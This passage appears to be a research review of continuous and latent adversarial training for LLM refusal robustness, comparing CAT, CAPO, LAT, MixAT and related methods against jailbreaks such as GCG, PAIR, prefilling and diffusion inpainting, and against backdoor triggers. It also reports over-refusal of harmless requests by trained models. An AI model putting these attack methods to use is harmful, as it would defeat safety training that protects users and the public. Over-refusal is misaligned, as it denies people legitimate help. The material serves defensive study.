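| Untargeted LAT (Llama-2-7B) | Residual stream at layer 4 | Several values of $\varepsilon$; values stay within the batch's normal range | Embeddings; all other layers |
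| Targeted LAT (jailbreak models) | Residual stream at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, at prompt positions; also embeddings, through the CAT-style training beneath it | Separate $\varepsilon$ at each layer, chosen by trial | Other layers; positions of the answer |
| CAT and CAPO | Embedding of each prompt token | 0.05 to 0.3 of the average embedding length | All hidden layers; extra embeddings next to the prompt; positions of the answer |
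| ReFAT | Refusal direction in harmful prompts, from layer 8 on (layer 7 in Gemma-7B) | None; depends on the gap between harmful and harmless prompts | All other directions; earlier layers |

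## What theory says about larger budgets and other layers

For a simple enough model, a little algebra shows when refusal survives an attack larger than the one in training. Suppose a model reads the activation $h$ at one layer, computes a refusal score

$$s(h) = w \cdot h + b$$

and refuses whenever the score is positive. An attacker adds a perturbation of length $r$. The most damaging one points directly against $w$ and lowers the score by $\lVert w\rVert r$, so an attack can succeed only if

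$$r > \frac{s(h)}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

The right-hand side is the margin, the distance from the activation to the nearest point where the model stops refusing. With $\lVert w\rVert = 2$ and $s = 0.3$, the margin is 0.15. An attack of length 0.1 can lower the score only to 0.1, so the model still refuses, but one of length 0.2 can lower it to −0.1, and the model then complies.

If the training budget was 0.1, any score above 0.2 was enough to keep the model refusing throughout the ball. To keep refusing under an attack of size 0.2, the model needs a score above 0.4. Robustness beyond the training budget therefore depends on the model having a larger margin than training required.

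Training may still produce some, because the toward loss keeps rewarding a more likely refusal until CAT's cutoffs take effect. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, by Shaopeng Fu and Di Wang, moves the cutoffs so that they take effect sooner, at 1.0 for the toward loss and −3.0 for the away loss. If the losses are averages over tokens, these correspond to probabilities of about 37% for each token of the refusal and 5% for each token of the harmful answer. Fu and Wang made the change because the original cutoffs hurt usefulness. They measured usefulness by win rate, the share of answers that a judge model prefers to those of an older OpenAI model, adjusted for length. With the new cutoffs, the win rate rose from 23.6% to 36.7% for Vicuna-7B but fell from 52.5% to 45.7% for Llama-3.1-8B.

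Margins also differ between requests, and an attacker can look for the ones with the thinnest. CAT minimises an average loss, which can be low even if a few requests have almost no margin. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* proposes a method called WARDEN that gives the training examples with the highest loss more weight. On Mistral-7B, one version of it cut CAT's average attack success rate, over direct requests and three kinds of jailbreak, from 10.0% to 5.6%. WARDEN keeps CAT's perturbation budget, so it may even out margins inside the ball, but it doesn't train the model any further out. (The method has an $\varepsilon$ of its own, which limits how far the reweighted training set may differ from the original and has nothing to do with the size of a perturbation.)

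If the attacker ablates the direction of $w$ in the linear model, $w \cdot h$ is zero for every prompt and the score is always $b$, so the model refuses either everything or nothing. A model that still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones after ablation must be using some other direction.

### Stretching between layers

Layers can also stretch or shrink a perturbation. Suppose activations have two entries, and the layers between an early point and a later one multiply the first entry by 10 and the second by 0.1. The developer trains against all perturbations of length up to 0.1 at the early layer. At the later layer, these perturbations fill an ellipse with semi-axes 1 and 0.01. An attacker who adds 0.1 along the second axis at the later layer goes ten times as far in that direction as training covered, even though the perturbation's length equals the training budget. To cause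 the same change from the early layer, the attacker would need a perturbation of length 1.

How much this matters depends on which axis the refusal score uses. Suppose the score at the later layer is 0.3 and $w = (0, 2)$. An attack there succeeds once its length exceeds 0.15. An attack at the early layer shrinks tenfold before it reaches the later layer, so its length has to exceed 1.5, which is 15 times the training budget. Someone who tested only the early layer would find the model very robust, even though an attack of length 0.2 at the later layer would break it.

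Training at the later layer instead doesn't solve the problem. An attack of length 0.1 along the first axis at the early layer has length 1 at the later layer, ten times a training budget of 0.1 there. Training at several layers, as in targeted LAT, covers a ball of perturbations at each of them, but the same stretching can happen between a trained layer and an untrained one.

The residual stream of a transformer carries a perturbation forward, so the layers must add nine times the original perturbation to make it ten times larger, or cancel nine tenths of it to make it ten times smaller. How much real models amplify or shrink perturbations has to be measured.

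### What nonlinear networks add

A real network has no fixed $w$. The slope of its refusal score changes with the prompt and the perturbation, so behaviour inside the training ball is a poor guide to behaviour outside it. Suppose training flattens the score at 0.3 for every perturbation up to length 0.1, but beyond that the score falls with a slope of 20. The model then fails at length 0.115, although extrapolating from its slope inside the ball would predict that no attack could succeed. The score could also level off outside the ball and never reach zero.

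Very large perturbations can also destroy the output. Most transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard size before each attention or MLP block, so a perturbation much longer than the activation leaves little of the prompt's signal in the block's input. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports that activations in Mistral-7B had a norm of 22.0 in the residual stream and 0.79 at the attention output of the same layer. A perturbation as long as the attention output would therefore be less than 4% as long as the residual activation. When the paper's experiments pushed residual-stream activations towards refusal as a defence, even the smallest push relative to the activation's norm made Mistral's output incoherent. The recorded attack success rate stayed at 100%, but because the text was incoherent, that rate is not evidence of usable harmful answers.

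A larger budget can't make the best available attack weaker. The ball of radius 0.2 contains the ball of radius 0.1, so an attacker with the larger budget can always use the smaller perturbation. If the measured success rate falls as the budget grows, under the same judge and sampling, the attack's search has probably failed, which is a sign of gradient masking.

### The in-context-learning theory of CAT

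Fu and Wang try to explain why training on small embedding perturbations protects a model against text attacks. They study a model that is simple enough for proofs and learns from examples in its prompt (in-context learning). Each prompt contains $N$ labeled examples $(x_i, y_i)$ with $y_i = u \cdot x_i$, where the hidden vector $u$ changes from prompt to prompt, and the model has to predict the label of a new input. It multiplies each input by an embedding matrix $W$ and passes the results through one layer of linear attention, which is attention without softmax.

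In training, an adversary shifts each embedded example $Wx_i$ by up to $\varepsilon$, as in CAT. At test time, a different adversary shifts the last $M$ examples by up to $\rho$ each, before the embedding step. These last examples stand in for an adversarial suffix. The main theorem bounds the model's expected squared error $R$ under the test attack:

$$R \le O\!\left(\frac{(1 + M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4 + \varepsilon^4}\right) + O(1)$$

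The $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of $W$, the factors by which $W$ stretches its input along its main axes. The smallest is $\sigma_{\min}$. The bound rises with the length and size of the attack and falls as the training budget $\varepsilon$ grows.

A one-dimensional case shows where the protection comes from. Let $W$ be a single number $m$, let the inputs have variance 1 and let the prompt be long. According to the paper's formula for the trained model, its prediction is then roughly the correct answer multiplied by

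$$\frac{m^2}{m^2 + \varepsilon^2}$$

With $m = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 3$, this factor is 0.1. An attack on one example moves the prediction a tenth as far as it would without adversarial training, but the prediction is also a tenth of what it should be. The model becomes robust by responding less to the whole prompt, which resembles the trade-off between robustness and usefulness in real models.

The theorem has other limits, even within the simplified model:

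- The constant at the end of the bound is large. In the proof it equals the average squared label, which is twice the error of a model that always predicts zero (the error includes a factor of one half). The bound therefore can't show that the trained model does better than one that ignores its prompt.
- The benefit of a larger $\varepsilon$ assumes a fixed embedding matrix. Doubling $m$ has the same effect on the factor above as halving $\varepsilon$, so a model could offset the perturbations by lengthening its embeddings. The proof treats a term containing $W$ as constant, although training can change $W$.
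- Fu and Wang solve a substitute training problem whose loss is an upper bound on the real one. A falling upper bound makes lower risk plausible but doesn't prove that the risk itself falls.

The theorem also covers only attacks on the input, so it gives no guarantee when an attacker shifts a language model's embeddings by more than $\varepsilon$ or perturbs its hidden layers. In the simplified model, inputs are continuous, so if $W$ has no zero singular values, a large enough change to the input can reproduce any change to the embedding. One could then extend the bound to larger embedding attacks, and it would grow with the square of their size. That argument fails for real text because most points in embedding space correspond to no token. The simplified model also has no sequence of hidden layers, so it can't be used to study an attack that moves from one layer to another.

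Related theory separates attacks on more positions from attacks of greater size. In an earlier paper, *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025), Fu, Wang and other colleagues prove a bound that depends on $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$, where $M_{\text{test}}$ is the suffix length in the attack and $M_{\text{train}}$ is the suffix length in training. By that measure, training on 10 positions protects against an attack on 100 as well as training on 20 protects against an attack on 400. In *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024), Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues found a similar pattern in experiments with small GPT-2-style models on regression tasks, where training against a few corrupted examples also protected against a larger number.

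Anwar and colleagues prove that an attacker who can replace a single example with values of any size can force a normally trained linear transformer to make any prediction. Adversarial training with a finite $\varepsilon$ doesn't remove this weakness from the one-dimensional model above. With a factor of 0.1, the attacker has to shift an example ten times as far for the same effect, which is still possible when there is no limit on the shift.

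### ER-CAT

The theorem suggests a way to improve CAT. The bound is smallest when no singular value of the embedding matrix is very large and none is very small. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a matrix with singular values 10 and 0.1, like the map between layers above, makes the ratio $\sum_i \sigma_i^4/(\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4)$ about 50 million. With two singular values of 1, it is about 2. Fu and Wang's method, embedding-regularised CAT (ER-CAT), therefore adds a penalty on the spread of the singular values around their mean $\bar\sigma$:

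$$L_{\text{ER-CAT}} = L_{\text{CAT}} + \beta \sum_i (\sigma_i - \bar\sigma)^2$$

They trained six models with CAT and with ER-CAT, always with $\varepsilon = 0.05$. They then ran six text attacks on 100 harmful requests and sampled five answers for each attack prompt. The table gives average attack success rates for GCG and PAIR, along with the win rate, all as percentages.

| Model | GCG, CAT | GCG, ER-CAT | PAIR, CAT | PAIR, ER-CAT | Win rate, CAT | Win rate, ER-CAT |
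|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 12.6 | 16.4 | 7.8 | 16.0 | 36.7 | 65.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.4 | 7.6 | 12.2 | 16.2 | 15.8 | 29.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 23.6 | 15.6 | 13.4 | 4.6 | 67.5 | 65.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.4 | 2.4 | 5.0 | 3.8 | 45.7 | 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.6 | 16.8 | 15.2 | 13.6 | 77.1 | 74.1 |
| Gemma-2B | 18.0 | 16.0 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 41.8 | 40.4 |

ER-CAT never improved a model's win rate and its robustness to GCG and PAIR together. Vicuna and Mistral became more useful but easier to attack, while the other four models became less useful but harder to attack. Some of these trade-offs look good. For example, Vicuna's win rate rose 28 points, while attack success rose four points under GCG and eight under PAIR. But Llama-3.1-8B lost 16 points of win rate for about one point of robustness to each attack.

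It is also unclear how much of the difference comes from the new penalty. Fu and Wang gave the adversarial loss a weight of 0.5 in CAT but only 0.1 in ER-CAT, and a lower weight alone could make a model more useful and less robust. A run with the lower weight and no penalty would separate the two effects, but they don't report one. When they varied $\beta$ from 0.2 to 1.0, GCG's success rate on Vicuna ranged from 12% to 30% with no clear trend. They suspect that the optimiser's rescaling of gradients hides the effect of $\beta$. The penalty did bring the singular values closer together, but they acknowledge that the change may have been too small.

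All six attacks use text, so the experiments don't test whether ER-CAT adds any margin against larger embedding perturbations.

### How much output an attacker can dictate

The best theoretical reason to expect unconstrained attacks to succeed comes from counting how much of the input the attacker controls. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, added freely chosen vectors to the activations of the first $a$ tokens, just after the embedding layer. He then measured how long a sequence of random tokens he could force the model to produce exactly. The length at which half of the attacks succeeded grew in proportion to $a$:

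$$t_{\max} = \kappa a$$

For the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, $\kappa$ was about 128, so controlling one token's activations was enough to dictate about 128 tokens of output. The smallest value among the eight models Fort tested was 24. Replacing input tokens was a far weaker attack. In the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, Fort needed about eight input tokens to force one output token.

Fort explains the difference by comparing bits. One activation in Pythia-1.4B has 2,048 entries of 16 bits each, or 32,768 bits. Each output token is a choice among about 50,000, which takes 15.6 bits, so 128 tokens take about 2,000 bits. The attacker therefore controls roughly 16 bits of input for every bit of output they dictate, a ratio Fort calls the attack resistance. It was between 15 and 25 for all five Pythia models and 49 for Microsoft's Phi-1.

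A jailbreak requires much less than this, since the attacker needs only some harmful answer, not exact wording. If the attacker controls 20 positions and dictating the first ten tokens of a compliant reply is enough, they need a $\kappa$ of only 0.5. To prevent this in a model like Pythia-1.4B, adversarial training would have to raise the attack resistance more than 250-fold.

By this measure, protecting a single direction would barely help. When Fort restricted the attack to a random fraction of the activation's entries, the length of output he could control fell in the same proportion. Protecting one dimension out of 2,048 would therefore reduce the attacker's capacity by about 0.05%.

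Still, counting bits shows only that the activations have enough capacity for an attack. A model whose output didn't depend on its input would have unlimited resistance, however large its activations. Fort's measurements show that ordinary models have far less resistance, but he tested no defended models, and he thinks adversarial training probably changes the resistance. His largest model had 2.8 billion parameters. He reports that attacks on later layers worked equally well, but those runs were exploratory and he gives no figures for them.

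Later experiments on text compression support the capacity result in larger models. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) placed one optimised vector before the text without changing the model's weights. With that vector, Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce passages of up to 1,568 tokens with at least 99% of tokens correct, given the correct preceding text at each step. For random words, which the model can't guess from its knowledge of language, the limit was 792 tokens. Capacity again grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors, and Llama-3.2-1B could reproduce 7,168 tokens with 16 vectors.

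Kuratov and colleagues also use the number of bits in the vector to calculate a ceiling, which is 1,931 tokens for a vector with 2,048 entries, as in Llama-3.2-1B. That model reached 512 tokens of ordinary text and 316 of random words, so much of the theoretical capacity goes unused, as in Fort's experiments. Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, found that two learned embeddings can make a model produce hundreds of correct tokens in a single forward pass. This control therefore doesn't depend on the model using each generated token to predict the next.

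These results apply particularly well to unconstrained embedding attacks, because an attacker who adds extra embeddings to a prompt has the same kind of control that Kuratov and colleagues had. The results are much less informative about an attack at two or three times the training budget. Fort left attacks of limited size to future work, and his scaling law doesn't include a norm, so it can't be used to calculate the attack size at which a defended model should fail.

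## Tests with jailbreak prompts and hidden triggers

Attacks made of real text lie far outside the region that CAT or LAT trains on. The resulting robustness still carries over well to attacks that add text to a harmful request, but much less reliably to attacks that reword it.

### CAT and CAPO against four text attacks

Xhonneux and colleagues attacked five chat models before and after training, using the first 40 requests in HarmBench's test set. They used GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN (a genetic algorithm that evolves readable jailbreak prompts), and an in-context attack that fills the prompt with examples of compliant answers. The table gives attack success rates before and after training, and the share of 40 harmless requests that the models answered, all as percentages.

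| Model and training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | In-context | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, CAT | 25 → 5 | 12.5 → 2.5 | 40 → 40 | 85 → 0 | 97.5 → 65 |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAPO | 25 → 0 | 12.5 → 0 | 40 → 0 | 85 → 17.5 | 97.5 → 90 |
| Gemma-2B, CAT | 70 → 5 | 12.5 → 5 | 27.5 → 15 | 42 → 0 | 100 → 100 |
| Gemma-2B, CAPO | 70 → 17.5 | 12.5 → 5 | 27.5 → 12.5 | 42 → 0 | 100 → 100 |
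| Mistral-7B, CAT | 87.5 → 17.5 | 65 → 0 | 90 → 77.5 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 100 |
| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 75 → 5 | 60 → 0 | 87.5 → 10 | 97.5 → 0 | 100 → 99 |
| Llama-2-7B, CAT | 42.5 → 5 | 10 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 97.5 → 95 |

(The paper's own table labels the trained Zephyr model CAPO, but its text and its list of training settings both describe CAT.)

Averaged over the five models, CAT cut GCG's success rate from 60% to 7.5% and AutoDAN's from 32% to 1.5%. PAIR's fell only from 49% to 28.5%. Most of that drop came from Zephyr, and PAIR's success rate on Phi-3-Mini did not change.

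A likely reason is that GCG leaves the harmful request unchanged and appends a suffix, while PAIR rewrites the request. CAT trains the model to refuse within a small distance of the original words' embeddings. If those words are still in the prompt, the model may still refuse regardless of the surrounding text, but a rewritten request has different embeddings. CAPO on Phi-3-Mini is an exception, since PAIR failed on all 40 requests.

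With 40 requests, each success adds 2.5 percentage points, so small differences mean little. Seven successes (17.5%) are compatible with a true rate between about 9% and 32%, and zero successes with a true rate of up to about 9%. The fall from 87.5% to 17.5% on Mistral-7B is far too large to be due to chance, but the difference between CAT and CAPO under GCG on Gemma could be due to chance.

Xhonneux and colleagues also ran Andriushchenko and colleagues' attack, which adapts to its target. It succeeded on every request against the original Phi-3-Mini and on none against the CAT and CAPO versions. It also failed on 39 of 40 requests against Zephyr with CAT, and never converged on the other one.

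R2D2, which trains on GCG suffixes, stopped GCG and AutoDAN completely on a Zephyr-style model. PAIR still succeeded 60% of the time according to the paper's table, but 40% according to its text. Training on real text is therefore not enough to protect against rewording if that text is all suffixes.

### What the perturbations contribute

Nearly all of CAPO's robustness comes from the perturbations. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained models with CAPO's loss but without perturbations, GCG's success rate fell by 2.5 percentage points on Gemma and rose by 2.5 points on Phi-3-Mini, a change of one request in each case. With perturbations, it fell by 52.5 points on Gemma and 25 points on Phi-3-Mini. Negative preference optimisation, another preference-based method tested without perturbations, did no better than CAPO's loss alone.

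The search for adversarial perturbations during training can be very crude. Training with a single large step cut GCG's success rate on Gemma from 70% to 7.5%. That is ten points lower than with the standard ten small steps, a difference of four requests. The one-step model lost slightly more general knowledge, with MMLU falling 2.5 points instead of 1.4. If one step is enough, finding the exact worst perturbation within the size limit may matter less than training the model to refuse when its inputs are perturbed. A control with random perturbations of the same size would test this, but the paper doesn't include one.

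Xhonneux and colleagues also report that a model's loss under continuous attack predicts its loss under GCG, with a correlation of 0.99 and a p-value of 0.0075. These two numbers together imply a very small sample. If four points have no true relationship and normally distributed values, every correlation between −1 and 1 is equally likely, so the two-sided p-value is

$$p = 1 - |r|$$

The correlation was almost certainly computed from four models. With four points, a p-value of 0.0075 gives $r = 0.9925$, which rounds to the reported 0.99. Three or five points don't fit both reported values, and seven points, the number of models in the neighbouring experiment on $\varepsilon$ and $\beta$, would give a p-value of about 0.00002.

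All four models are CAPO versions of Gemma, and a single extreme model among four can produce a high correlation. Xhonneux and colleagues suggest that continuous attacks could serve as a low-compute substitute for GCG in testing. Four versions of one small model are weak evidence for that, and the correlation can't justify replacing PAIR with continuous attacks.

### Refusing the wrong requests

A model can look robust because it refuses requests based on how they are phrased. HarmBench's requests are mostly commands, so Xhonneux and colleagues wrote 40 harmless commands in the same style. The R2D2 model answered only 42.5% of them. It refused to tell a story when the user ordered it to, but agreed when the user asked politely. Most CAT models answered nearly all of the commands, but Phi-3-Mini with CAT refused about a third.

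Another test used politely rephrased harmful requests, with no other attack. CAT still lowered the success rate, from 52.5% to 0% on Zephyr, from 42.5% to 15% on Mistral-7B and from 25% to 10% on Phi-3-Mini. On Gemma, the CAPO-trained model complied with 10% of requests and the original with 5%, a difference of only two requests.

Standard tests of usefulness miss much of this because researchers usually run MMLU without the chat template, the markers that format a prompt as part of a conversation. R2D2 scored 61.7% on MMLU that way, slightly more than the original Zephyr, even though it refused most harmless commands in chat. When Xhonneux and colleagues asked the models 5,700 MMLU questions in chat form, R2D2 refused 308 and Zephyr with CAT refused 217. The other CAT models they tested refused 20 or fewer, and the original models refused none.

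### Targeted LAT against jailbreaks

Sheshadri and colleagues tested targeted LAT with six kinds of request, including direct requests with no attack. In one of the attacks, prefilling, the attacker writes the start of the model's answer. Another, AutoPrompt, is an older gradient-guided search over tokens. The table gives MMLU scores and success rates under the StrongReject judge, all as percentages. Results for trained models are averages over three training runs.

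| Model and training | Direct | PAIR | Prefilling | AutoPrompt | GCG | Examples plus GCG | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, original | 0.0 | 17.7 | 27.7 | 8.2 | 16.8 | 20.8 | 46.4 |
| Llama-2-7B, R2D2 | 0.0 | 6.5 | 7.3 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 44.1 |
| Llama-2-7B, refusal and embedding-space training | 0.2 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 44.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 8.6 | 8.9 | 48.8 | 15.1 | 19.7 | 16.5 | 63.8 |
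| Llama-3-8B, refusal training | 0.0 | 14.3 | 13.5 | 1.0 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 63.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, full targeted LAT | 0.0 | 3.3 | 6.8 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 61.3 |

On Llama-2, adding the latent attack to the embedding-space training gave the lowest average success rate of all the trained models, and the resulting model matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure. Refusal and embedding-space training alone had already cut the average over the six columns from 15.2% to 1.7%, so the latent attack could lower it by at most another 1.7 points. Under the HarmBench judge, the model with only refusal and embedding-space training averaged about 7.2%, which leaves more room for improvement. Adding the latent attack also raised compliance with harmless requests from 94.4% to 96.2%, but lowered the score on MT-Bench, a test of answer quality, from 0.622 to 0.586.

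The effect of ordinary refusal training is clearer on Llama-3, where training without perturbations reduced the average success rate from 19.6% to 6.0%. The complete method reduced it to 1.8%, so refusal training alone accounted for about three quarters of the total improvement. CAPO's loss, by contrast, had almost no effect without an attack. The difference may come from the data or from the loss, since refusal training pushes directly against harmful answers, while a slight shift in the model's preference is enough to satisfy CAPO's loss.

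Refusal training alone raised PAIR's success rate on Llama-3 from 8.9% to 14.3%, and only the complete method brought it below 8.9%. The paper does not include a Llama-3 model trained with embedding-space attacks but not latent ones, so the improvement could come from either kind of perturbation.

Sheshadri and colleagues also compared targeted with untargeted LAT on Llama-3. The untargeted version did less damage to general performance. Its robustness was similar or slightly worse under most attacks, but much worse under prefilling and GCG. Both attacks push the model towards a particular compliant opening, as the targeted search does in training.

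The researchers then jailbroke their Llama-3 model by hand, though they found it relatively difficult. One successful prompt, which needed no gradients, second model or unusual characters, presented the harmful question as a follow-up to something the user had heard at school.

### Hidden triggers

A backdoored model behaves normally until a secret phrase appears in the prompt, and then answers harmful requests. The phrase is ordinary text, but a developer trying to remove the backdoor doesn't know it and so can't train on it. Hubinger and colleagues found earlier that adversarial training on text sometimes strengthened such a backdoor instead of removing it.

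Sheshadri and colleagues used five models that Rando and colleagues had trained to have backdoors. They compared direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer to another, with DPO under latent attack. The training data came from a public collection of harmless and harmful answers and did not include the triggers. A separate reward model scored the models' answers, giving safer answers higher scores. The table covers the four backdoors with a complete set of scores.

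| Backdoor | Trigger present: original | Trigger present: DPO | Trigger present: DPO with LAT | No trigger: original | No trigger: DPO with LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 4.3 |
| B | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 1.5 | 3.9 |
| C | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| D | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 4.0 |

DPO alone left every score well below zero when the trigger was present, and on the fifth model it strengthened the backdoor. Adding LAT raised the scores to between 0.0 and 2.8. This is good evidence for the basic idea behind latent attacks, because the search for perturbations did not use the trigger, yet training against them still weakened the trigger's effect inside the model. Casper and colleagues had also tried untargeted LAT on planted triggers, and it helped in some cases.

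The triggers still had some effect after LAT, lowering scores by 1.1 to 3.9 points. For backdoor C, the gap fell from 7.9 points to 3.9, so about half of the effect remained. Average reward also doesn't measure how often the model still gave a harmful answer, which is what an attacker with the trigger would care about.

In a second version of the experiment, the developers had approximate triggers that a red team had reconstructed. Combining LAT with training on these triggers raised the scores further, to 0.7 for backdoor C and between 2.4 and 3.8 for the other four. With DPO and the same triggers, four of the five scores stayed at or below zero. LAT usually lowered MMLU scores by less than one point compared with DPO, but one model trained with approximate triggers lost 2.3 points.

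Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that LAT solves the "sleeper agent" problem that Hubinger and colleagues raised. This goes beyond their evidence, because they tested different models, and the training data already included examples of the kind of harm the backdoors produced. A developer who didn't know what the hidden behaviour looked like couldn't target the search in the same way.

### Rewording attacks and mixed training

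*MixAT* compares continuous and text-based training most directly. It uses 40 HarmBench requests and seven kinds of attack, including simply making the request directly. The attacks also include PAP, which paraphrases a request using persuasion techniques, and a collection of jailbreaks written by people. Since an attacker can try all seven, the paper also reports how often at least one succeeded. The last column below gives the share of XSTest's 250 harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that the model answered. All figures are percentages.

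| Model | Training | PAP | PAIR | GCG | Human jailbreaks | At least one of seven | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | None | 87.5 | 97.5 | 85.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.8 |
| Zephyr-7B | CAT, released model | 40.0 | 42.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 70.0 | 50.8 |
| Zephyr-7B | PAP text only | 2.5 | 15.0 | 55.0 | 57.5 | 77.5 | 94.0 |
| Zephyr-7B | MixAT | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.5 | 5.0 | 15.0 | 74.0 |
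| Llama-3-8B | None | 45.0 | 67.5 | 47.5 | 82.5 | 90.0 | 98.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | CAT, retrained | 30.0 | 70.0 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 82.5 | 48.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | Targeted LAT, released model | 22.5 | 20.0 | 0.0 | 25.0 | 40.0 | 63.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | Targeted LAT, retrained | 30.0 | 37.5 | 17.5 | 52.5 | 67.5 | 84.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | MixAT | 0.0 | 2.5 | 22.5 | 0.0 | 25.0 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | None | 57.5 | 82.5 | 70.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.2 |
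| Qwen2.5-14B | CAT, retrained | 30.0 | 72.5 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 92.5 | 52.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Targeted LAT, retrained | 30.0 | 42.5 | 27.5 | 2.5 | 75.0 | 78.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | MixAT | 0.0 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 15.0 | 40.4 |

These tests show CAT's weakness against rewording more clearly than the original paper did. On Llama-3, CAT reduced GCG's success rate from 47.5% to 7.5% but left PAIR's at about 70%. On Zephyr, PAIR succeeded 42.5% of the time against the released CAT model, compared with 10% in Xhonneux and colleagues' tests. The requests differed somewhat, and PAIR was also stronger in the newer tests, succeeding 97.5% of the time against the undefended model, compared with 87.5% in the original paper.

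Training only on paraphrases has the opposite weakness. On Zephyr, it nearly eliminated PAP but left GCG at 55%. MixAT combines the two by moving the centre of the ball. If $R(x)$ is the set of paraphrases of a request $x$, it trains on

$$\{\,x' + \delta \;:\; x' \in R(x),\ \lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le \varepsilon\,\}$$

in about half of the batches, and on perturbations of the original request in the rest. The budget doesn't need to grow, because the paraphrase covers the distance that a small $\delta$ can't.

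Training on plain paraphrases in some batches and perturbed requests in others works less well than MixAT. At least one attack succeeded on 22.5% of requests on Zephyr and 37.5% on Llama-3, compared with 15.0% and 25.0% for MixAT. (The paper's text gives 12.5% for MixAT on Zephyr.) Preparing all the attacks in advance against the original model also weakened the defence, with rates of 25% on Zephyr and 52.5% on Llama-3. As in R2D2, the attacks need to be updated as the model changes.

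MixAT makes models more robust, but it also makes them refuse too often. The Llama-3 and Qwen models trained with it answered only about 40% of the XSTest requests, and those trained with CAT answered about half. CAT's near-perfect scores on the 40 harmless commands from Xhonneux and colleagues gave too favourable a picture, because most of those commands don't sound dangerous.

For targeted LAT, the results depend heavily on which copy of the model one tests. The released Llama-3 model failed against at least one attack on 40% of requests. The researchers couldn't reproduce that robustness when they retrained the model with the public code, and their version failed on 67.5%. Zephyr was even harder to defend. One version nearly kept its MMLU score, but it fell from 81.0% to 50.3% on ARC-Easy, a set of simple science questions, and still failed on 97.5% of requests. Another failed on 52.5%,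 but its MMLU score fell from 56.2% to 22.9%, roughly what guessing would give.

### Reweighting, and how far measurements disagree

WARDEN, which gives the hardest training examples more weight, also makes CAPO more robust. In *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, the average success rate over direct requests, human jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG fell from 44.1% to 20.6% on Mistral-7B and from 22.6% to 12.1% on Zephyr. The Mistral model stayed about as useful, but the share of harmless requests the Zephyr model answered fell from 97.5% to 47.5%. A Llama-3 model trained with one WARDEN version of CAT resisted all four attacks but answered only 65% of harmless requests. Another, trained with a different version, answered every harmless request, but GCG succeeded against it 17.5% of the time.

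The tests don't include PAIR or any other attack that rewrites a request to suit the model it targets, so the averages leave out the kind of attack where CAT does worst. The paper acknowledges that reweighting familiar examples can't guarantee protection against very different attacks.

Its results for ordinary CAT also conflict with earlier ones. On Llama-2-7B, CAT barely changed GCG's success rate, which was 32.5% before training and 30% to 32.5% after. Xhonneux and colleagues had found that the rate fell from 42.5% to 5% on the same model, and Fu and Wang measured 23.6% after CAT, with five answers per attack.

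Attack success rates differ between papers even for undefended models. GCG's measured success rate against the original Llama-3-8B is 10% in the WARDEN tests, 47.5% in the MixAT tests, and either 19.7% or 59.6% in the tests by Sheshadri and colleagues, depending on the judge. A low rate for a defended model is therefore weak evidence that the defense works unless the same team ran the same attack on the original model and found a high rate.

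### Prompts from diffusion models

The robustness of targeted LAT and MixAT mostly disappears under a newer attack. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) uses a diffusion language model, which fills in missing text in any order instead of writing from left to right. The attacker starts with a harmful answer, and the model fills in a prompt that could plausibly have come before it, which the paper calls inpainting. The attack needs no access to the target model, and the same prompts work on many targets.

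The researchers tested the attack on 100 harmful requests and compared it with established attacks and with Best-of-N, which makes random changes to the characters of a prompt. The table gives success rates, in percent, on versions of Llama-3-8B. The MixAT model is the variant that also trains on some GCG suffixes.

| Attack | No defence | Targeted LAT | Circuit breakers | MixAT with GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
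| GCG | 70 | 20 | 8 | 1 |
| AutoDAN | 59 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| PAIR | 25 | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| Best-of-N | 100 | 6 | 77 | 2 |
| Inpainting | 100 | 98 | 100 | 88 |

In MixAT's own tests, at least one of seven attacks had succeeded on only 15% of requests against this variant.

Part of the difference comes from the number of attempts. The attacker generates 2,000 prompts per request and needs only one to work. If each prompt had an independent 0.1% chance of success, at least one would work about 86% of the time, a result like MixAT's. The defences make the attacker try more prompts, but inpainting takes so little compute that this offers little protection. The quality of the prompts also matters, since Best-of-N had 2,000 attempts per request too and reached only 6% against targeted LAT and 2% against MixAT.

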